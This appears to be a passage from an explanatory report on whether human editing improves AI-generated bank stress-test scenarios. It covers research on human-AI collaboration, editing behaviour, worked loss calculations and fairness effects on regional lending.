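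The effect of combining humans and AI also depended on the kind of task. It was negative when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and appeared positive when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Rewriting a scenario resembles a creative task, whereas approving one is more like choosing between fixed options.

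These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and the losses seemed to be shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer research has not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

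The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never test the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments, and results vary greatly from one study to the next. AI agents did most of the finding and reading of papers, with small checks by the researchers. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction. A bank that compares edited scenarios only with what its economists would write alone will probably see an improvement, even if the unedited AI drafts were better still.

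*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, too few for a conclusion. The newer finding is exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. It fits the bird and hotel results, since dividing the work lets each side do what it does best.

Feedback may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants the right answer after each case. In those studies, human-AI combinations tended to do better than the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.12). In the rest they tended to do worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when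 the AI's output included explanations, with g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about these studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, scenario editing resembles the studies with worse results, because editors read the model's reasons and almost never learn the outcome.

Combining separate human and AI judgements can improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors, which partly cancelled out. An editor who starts from the model's draft adopts some of its errors, so fewer errors cancel out. For a single number such as the growth shock, a bank may do better to average the model's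 figure with one an economist chose independently.

### What editors do to AI-written text

Most of a scenario is prose, and researchers have recorded people's keystrokes as they edit AI-written prose. In Hazra, Lee and colleagues' *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three summaries of research papers. Some summaries were the published originals and others were written by GPT-4o, and half of the editors were told which kind they had. Editors were paid $15 and could earn another $15 if reviewers accepted their version, which meant that at least two of three reviewers had to rate it better than the published summary.

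| Summary the editor received | Accepted, source hidden from editor | Accepted, source disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by AI | 70.6% | 77.3% |
| Written by people | 73.0% | 73.6% |

None of these differences is statistically clear. Edited AI text was about as acceptable as edited human text, but reviewers never rated the AI summaries before editing, so the unedited drafts might have done equally well. Summaries with more edits were accepted more often, which could mean that editing helps or that careful people both edit more and write better.

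When editors didn't know the source, they changed AI summaries less than human ones (about 245 characters compared with 310). They also found the AI summaries more readable, and the more readable a summary seemed, the less they changed it. Editors with doctorates were the exception and changed the AI versions more. A bank that measures an editor's effort by the amount of changed text could therefore mistake a fluent draft for a good one.

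*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured writing quality in 869 of these editing sessions, using criteria such as whether a sentence makes clear who does what. Before editing, the AI summaries had clearer sentences than the human ones but weaker links between sentences. These differences remained after an average of about 300 small edits per summary. Edits improved the weakest passages and made the strongest ones worse, so overall quality hardly changed.

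Part of that pattern may be statistical, since a passage with an extremely low or high score will usually move closer to the average after almost any change. But even if the edits were random, the practical advice for a bank would still be to direct editors to weak passages and ask them to leave good ones alone.

Some editors also edited more cautiously when they knew that AI had written the text. Among those with at least a master's degree, the share of edits that reorganised a passage fell by 16 percentage points, while the share that replaced words and phrases rose by 19 points. Replacing phrases worked well on weak sentences in this study, but it can't repair a scenario whose events don't lead to one another. The study didn't measure whether statements were true, so it can't show whether editors would notice a false claim about interest rates.

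Editing by another language model produced similar results. The models improved individual sentences and brought the weakest summaries up to average, but they struggled with the links between sentences and made the best summaries worse.

Editing also adds less variety than a bank might hope. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI-written text to match their own style. They partly succeeded, but the edited text was still much closer to the model's style than to their unaided writing (g = −1.43). If ten economists edit drafts from the same model, their scenarios may therefore still resemble one another. However, the experiment measured style rather than ideas, so its measure would miss the variety an economist adds by changing the cause of a crisis.

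Editors can also reduce variety in the numbers. Suppose three drafts have growth shocks of −3, −5 and −7 points, and an economist who thinks of −4 as a normal recession moves each one halfway towards it, to −3.5, −4.5 and −5.5. Raters might find each scenario more plausible, but the gap between the mildest and the harshest has halved from 4 points to 2.

### Two edits to the port-strike scenario

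In the original port-strike draft, the bank loses €77 million, including €32 million on its €2 billion of loans to manufacturers. An economist notices that the draft leaves out how the strike affects the manufacturers' cash. The manufacturers can't ship finished goods, so customers don't pay them, and they borrow more to cover wages.

The bank has promised these companies another €500 million in credit lines. Its records from a shorter strike suggest that they would draw 60% of it, or €300 million, and that 6% of them would default instead of 4%. The loan loss becomes:

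€2,300 million × 6% × 40% = €55.2 million

The total stress loss rises from €77 million to about €100 million. The bank also has to find €300 million in cash during a crisis.

This edit uses information that the model didn't have, the kind that made large adjustments to sales forecasts worthwhile. But editing the prose isn't enough. Someone also has to add the credit lines to the loss calculation, because growth, inflation and the interest rate haven't changed, and a loss model that uses only those three numbers would still give €77 million.

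Suppose the model also writes a harsher version in which growth falls by seven points. The economist changes this to five and writes, "no recession here has been that deep." If the default rate rises by 0.75 points for every point of lost growth, as in the original example, the edit lowers the default rate from 6.25% to 4.75% and the loan loss from €50 million to €38 million.

The precedent is true, but it is a poor reason, because the bank ran the exercise to learn about events without one. A rough calculation would have been more useful. Suppose that 30% of the economy's output depends on the ports and the closure stops half of it for five months:

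30% × ½ × 5/12 = 6.25% of a year's output

That estimate ignores knock-on effects and any production that companies could make up later. Seven points looks reasonable on that estimate, and five looks too mild. If only 10% of output depended on the ports, the direct loss would be about 2%, and the economist would have a good case for a much smaller shock.

Both edits are large and have a written reason, but the first reason adds a fact about the bank, while the second only compares the scenario with the past. The evidence favours edits that correct a calculation, add a missing consequence or use information that the model lacked. It gives less support to making small adjustments, polishing prose that is already clear, or softening a number because it looks unfamiliar. Much of this evidence comes from sales forecasts and research summaries, so a bank should test whether it holds for its own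 scenarios.

### How a bank could measure its own edits

A bank that saves every raw draft already has most of the material for the missing experiment. It can show the raw and edited versions of a scenario side by side, in random order and without the edit log, to colleagues who didn't edit it, and ask them which is better on each of the five qualities.

As with planted errors, a small sample gives only a rough answer. If raters prefer the edited version in 36 of 60 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 71%, so the edits might not have improved quality. At the same 60% rate across 240 pairs, the range narrows to 54% to 66%. A small bank could share anonymous pairs with other banks to get a larger sample.

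Raters may share the editors' preference for familiar recessions, so the bank should also plant errors for editors to repair. It can remove an important consequence, such as the manufacturers' unpaid bills, from some sound drafts and count how often editors restore it. It can also mix in severe drafts with numbers backed by a calculation and count how often editors soften them. An editor who restores 12 of 20 missing consequences but softens 8 of 20 sound numbers improves some drafts and worsens others, which a single average score would hide.

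The direction of ordinary edits is also informative. If 38 of 50 changes to growth shocks make the recession milder, the pattern is probably not due to chance. The model's scenarios may be too severe, or the editors may be too optimistic. The reasons given for those 38 changes should help distinguish between these explanations, especially if most refer only to past recessions.

Some parts of a scenario can eventually be checked against real events. A five-month port closure may never happen, but shorter strikes, jumps in the oil price and sudden rises in interest rates are fairly common. The bank can record what the draft and the edited version each imply about a smaller event, such as how much food prices rise after a two-week closure. If that event occurs, the bank can see which version was closer. Accuracy on small shocks doesn't guarantee accuracy on large ones, but the comparison would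 give editors some of the feedback they otherwise lack.

To compare losses before and after editing, the bank has to keep the rest of the calculation fixed. In Soleimani's study, the same average loss was 3.94 times the ordinary VaR under one method of estimating VaR and 2.43 times under another. A change of method between the draft and the final version could easily look like the effect of an edit.

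The bank should also include a simple scenario in the comparison. Soleimani built one without a language model by lowering growth by three points and raising inflation and interest rates by one point each in every country. An economist can do that in a few minutes. If the edited scenarios reveal no weak points that the simple one misses, the editors are improving only the prose.

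## Whether human editing improves fairness

A scenario can improve on all five of these qualities and still be unfair to a region or a group of borrowers. Fairness is harder to define for a scenario than for a loan application, because a scenario involves no decision about an individual.

### What an unfair scenario would look like

One possible standard is equal treatment, under which countries, regions or sectors in similar circumstances get similar shocks. Averages from Soleimani's main GPT run show how hard this is to apply:

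| | Baseline growth | Average growth in the scenarios | Average shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2.1% | −2.0% | −4.1 pp |
| Italy | 0.5% | −3.0% | −3.5 pp |

The US gets the larger shock, but Italy has the deeper recession. If an editor gave both countries a shock of −3.8 points, growth would be −1.7% in the US and −3.3% in Italy, which would widen the gap in growth. A bank therefore has to decide whether the difference in shocks or the difference in growth matters before it asks anyone to correct either.

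Narratives can also be unfair by relying on stereotypes. A model might regularly blame one country's crises on corrupt officials and another's on bad luck. In the first version of the study, Soleimani warned that model output can reflect geopolitical and linguistic bias. He recommended bias audits, sources in several languages and human review of how narratives frame events. The revised prototype still takes its headlines only from English-language news, even for Japan and Italy. Soleimani has not measured whether this leads to stereotypes.

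### How a scenario can reduce lending

The most serious harm is probably indirect, when a bank responds to a scenario by lending less to a region or a kind of borrower. Suppose the bank in the port-strike example has also lent €200 million to small firms in the coastal region around the ports:

1. The narrative describes the whole region as vulnerable, so risk staff raise the default rate they assume for its small firms from 5% to 8%.
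2. The bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, so the stress loss rises from €4 million to €6.4 million, or 3.2% of the loans.
3. The bank has only €4 million of capital available for these loans, which at 3.2% supports €125 million of lending.
4. The bank declines to renew €75 million of loans.

Some of this cut may be justified. If a quarter of the firms depend on the ports, the 8% rate is right for them and 5% for the rest. The average is then 5.75%, and the same capital supports about €174 million, so the bank needs to cut only €26 million. The other €49 million comes from a narrative that described every firm in the region as vulnerable. If many of the region's business owners belong to an ethnic minority, the cuts also fall heavily on that group, although the scenario never mentions the group.

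An editor could prevent this by changing "the coastal region" to "firms that ship through the ports", as long as someone also changes the default rates.

Real banks have responded to official stress tests in a similar way. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2018) found that affected US banks supplied less credit to small businesses and charged more for it. The banks raised interest rates mainly where they had branches and cut lending most where they had none. The journal version (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) describes a shift from riskier markets to safer ones.

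The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* found that total small-business credit did not fall, so other lenders presumably replaced most of what the tested banks withdrew. Individual borrowers may still have paid more or lost a lender who knew them.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Tests and Capital Surcharges Are Curtailing Lending to Small Businesses* is more pessimistic, especially about low- and moderate-income communities. It cites research finding that the four largest US banks cut small-business lending after the 2008 crisis, and that jobs and wages then grew more slowly in counties where those banks had a large presence. The institute represents banks that would benefit from lower capital requirements, and stress tests were only one of many changes in that period. An internal AI-written scenario would also usually have less influence on a bank's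 capital than an official test.

### From "fairness" to "consistency"

The first version of Soleimani's study included "fairness cards", which compared average loss multiples between countries. The gaps were only a few hundredths, which Soleimani took as a sign that the system did not systematically favour or penalise any country. In the revised version, Soleimani calls the same kind of comparison a consistency check and deliberately avoids the word "fairness". Soleimani's reasons are that the data contain no protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex that should not influence a decision), the task has no fairness criterion, and nobody has argued that the G7 countries should face equal risk.

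The last reason is convincing because a country that imports most of its energy should lose more from an oil shock than one that exports it. Equal losses could mean that the model had failed to account for this difference. In the revised study, the gap between the highest and lowest country averages was 0.25–0.33 for GPT, or 6–8% of the average multiple, and 0.70–0.80 for Llama. These gaps are much larger than in the first version, but they largely reflect the baselines, so they don't show that the system became less fair.

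The lack of a protected attribute is a weaker argument. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (Glasserman and Li, 2022) examines the Federal Reserve's principle that two banks with the same portfolio should get the same stress-test result for it. A bank's identity doesn't need protection the way race does, but under this principle it is not a legitimate basis for predicting losses. A similar rule for scenarios would be that changing the name of a country or region should not change the shock if the economic facts stay the same.

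Leaving out the bank's name doesn't satisfy such a rule, because other information can act as a proxy for it. Glasserman and Li imagine a bank that monitors its borrowers badly because its computer systems are outdated, and that also happens to lend heavily to energy companies. A model fitted to many banks' losses would attribute part of the losses from poor monitoring to the energy loans.

Suppose this bank has half its loans in energy and loses 5% in a downturn, while a well-run bank has a tenth in energy and loses 2%. Suppose also that energy loans are no riskier than others. A line through these two points predicts a 5% loss for any bank with half its loans in energy, even a well-run one.

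Glasserman and Li prefer to fix this by giving each bank its own constant when fitting the model, so that the constant absorbs the effect of bad management. When predicting losses, the supervisor replaces these constants with their average. With enough data to separate the two effects, the model in this example would predict 3.5% for both banks, and energy lending would no longer raise any bank's predicted loss. The prediction is too low for the badly run bank and too high for the well-run one, so equal treatment makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

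Soleimani's change of wording suits the prototype, whose final output is losses on investment funds. Once a bank uses scenarios to decide where to lend, the results affect people and small firms, and protected attributes can matter even if no scenario mentions them. The bank then needs a fairness criterion as well as a consistency check.

### When professionals could overrule a biased AI

Reviewers can reduce unfairness only if they notice it and correct it in the right direction. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In their experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals followed even clear AI advice only about 55% of the time.

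The "applicants" were 528 people in Italy and Germany who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had performed.

They trained two AIs on these results: a generic one that used gender and nationality, and a fair one that used neither. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional then chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, and the others knew which kind they had.

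| | Without AI | With the fair AI | With the generic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Favoured women | No clear preference | Shifted towards men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Little change | Favoured Germans more strongly |

The nationality result is the clearer evidence that oversight failed. Professionals could ignore the generic AI's advice, and often did, but it still moved their choices further against Italians.

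The gender result is less clear. According to the summary, the generic AI created a bias against women. In the detailed results, the bias shifted from against men to against women only among male participants. Overall, it remained against men but was weaker. The AI's preference for men partly offset the participants' preference for women, so two opposite biases can produce a fairly even outcome. A bank that looks only at its final scenarios could mistake that outcome for fair treatment.

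The professionals' own preferences added to the AI's influence on their choices. People who had said beforehand that they preferred Italian applicants chose more of them, and this effect was about as strong with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in their conference paper that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. That is probably true of some choices, but the fair AI did not increase the effect of those preferences.

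Overriding the AI made the bankers' choices less profitable without reliably making them fairer. Applicants chosen by bankers without AI repaid an average of 109 units per 100 lent, no better than a random choice. Bankers with the generic AI got 110, but would have got 120 by always following it. Those with the fair AI got 107, but would have got 115 by always following it.

Participants were also poor judges of the AIs' fairness and of their own reliance on them. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than others to follow it. A bank should therefore not treat reviewers' assurances that a scenario looked fair as strong evidence that it was fair.

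In interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Likewise, someone whose job is to make a stress test severe enough may not consider who would lose credit unless the instructions require it.

Editing a recession scenario is quite different from choosing between two applicants, as the participants did. They saw each applicant's gender and nationality, while a scenario reviewer may see only a region or a sector, so unfairness is probably harder to notice. Encouragingly for banks, the banking professionals did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age when they worked without AI, although they gave more weight to income. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment supports that conclusion.

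### When edits widen or narrow a gap

Human edits can create a difference between regions that the model's drafts did not have. Suppose the drafts have an average growth shock of −4 points for both the bank's home region and a distant one. Editors know the home region's firms well and make 40% of its scenarios one point milder, but only 20% of the distant region's. The averages become −3.6 and −3.8, a gap of 0.2 points. If the home region had started at −4.2, the same edits would have closed a 0.2-point gap. The number of edits therefore doesn't show whether editing made the scenarios fairer.

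The home region's firms may be more resilient, in which case the edits are correct, but editors' familiarity with the region can produce the same pattern. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals choosing without AI were less likely to pick an applicant from a country other than their own. To separate the two explanations, the bank can have editors collect the same information about both regions before they edit either region's scenarios.

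The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem when banks asked it to reconsider their stress-test results. Glasserman and Li describe five such requests in 2020. Regions Financial argued that the models did not account for its protection against interest-rate changes, and Goldman Sachs argued that they left out information about the quality of its mortgage loans. The Federal Reserve rejected all five and kept using the same models for every bank.

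Some of the objections may have been right, so this policy probably reduces accuracy. But case-by-case exceptions would favour whoever argues best. A bank that lets regional managers challenge a scenario can avoid this by applying each accepted argument to every region where it holds.

Nobody appears to have tested whether editors remove stereotypes from model-written scenarios or add their own. In the studies of people editing AI-written research summaries, most changes were small, which suggests that editing may improve fairness only to a limited extent. Small edits can remove an insulting phrase, but they won't change a scenario library in which the crisis always starts in the same region.

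### Checks across many scenarios

A reviewer can't see that kind of pattern in a single scenario. Suppose 30% of a model's scenarios about one region attribute the crisis to bad government, compared with 15% of those about another. A reviewer who reads one scenario about each region has only a 26% chance of seeing that explanation in the first and not in the second. Nearly two thirds of the time, it appears in both or in neither. Each scenario may also be reasonable, since governments do sometimes cause crises.

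With 120 scenarios about each region, the expected counts are 36 (30%) and 18 (15%). The true difference could plausibly be from about 5 to 25 percentage points, which is enough to justify a closer look. The range is wider if scenarios from the same template tend to repeat the same story.

The bank can run several checks of this kind:

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
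| Change only the region's name and generate again | Shocks that depend on the name | The name may convey real economic facts |
| Compare regions within the same template | Differences that the choice of event doesn't explain | Regions may differ for good reasons |
| Count causes, blame and vulnerable groups | Repeated stereotypes | Someone has to define the categories |
| Compare edits by region, size and direction | Gaps that editors create or close | Editors may have better information about some regions |
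| Compare stress losses and lending by region and type of borrower | Indirect harm | Demand for loans also changes |

The name test needs many repetitions. When Soleimani ran identical prompts twice, the growth shocks differed by 0.16–0.17 points on average and by as much as 1.3 points. A 0.2-point difference after changing the name once could therefore easily be chance. The bank should also put the relevant facts in the prompt, such as how much energy the region imports, so that the model is less likely to infer them from the name.

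Searching for unusual scenarios is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Soleimani found at most three outliers per portfolio in any run, but if every scenario about a region is too harsh by the same amount, none of them will stand out from the others.

The experts and policymakers who discussed the Joint Research Centre's results emphasised checking real outcomes over compliance with rules. For a bank, that means tracing how a scenario affects its lending decisions. Many banks don't record borrowers' ethnicity, so they may have to compare neighbourhoods instead, which can hide differences within each one.

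The bank can also compare each region's stress loss before and after an edit. In the coastal example, limiting the higher default rate to firms that depend on the ports reduces the region's stress loss from €6.4 million to €4.6 million. The bank can then check whether similar edits reduced losses for comparable firms elsewhere.
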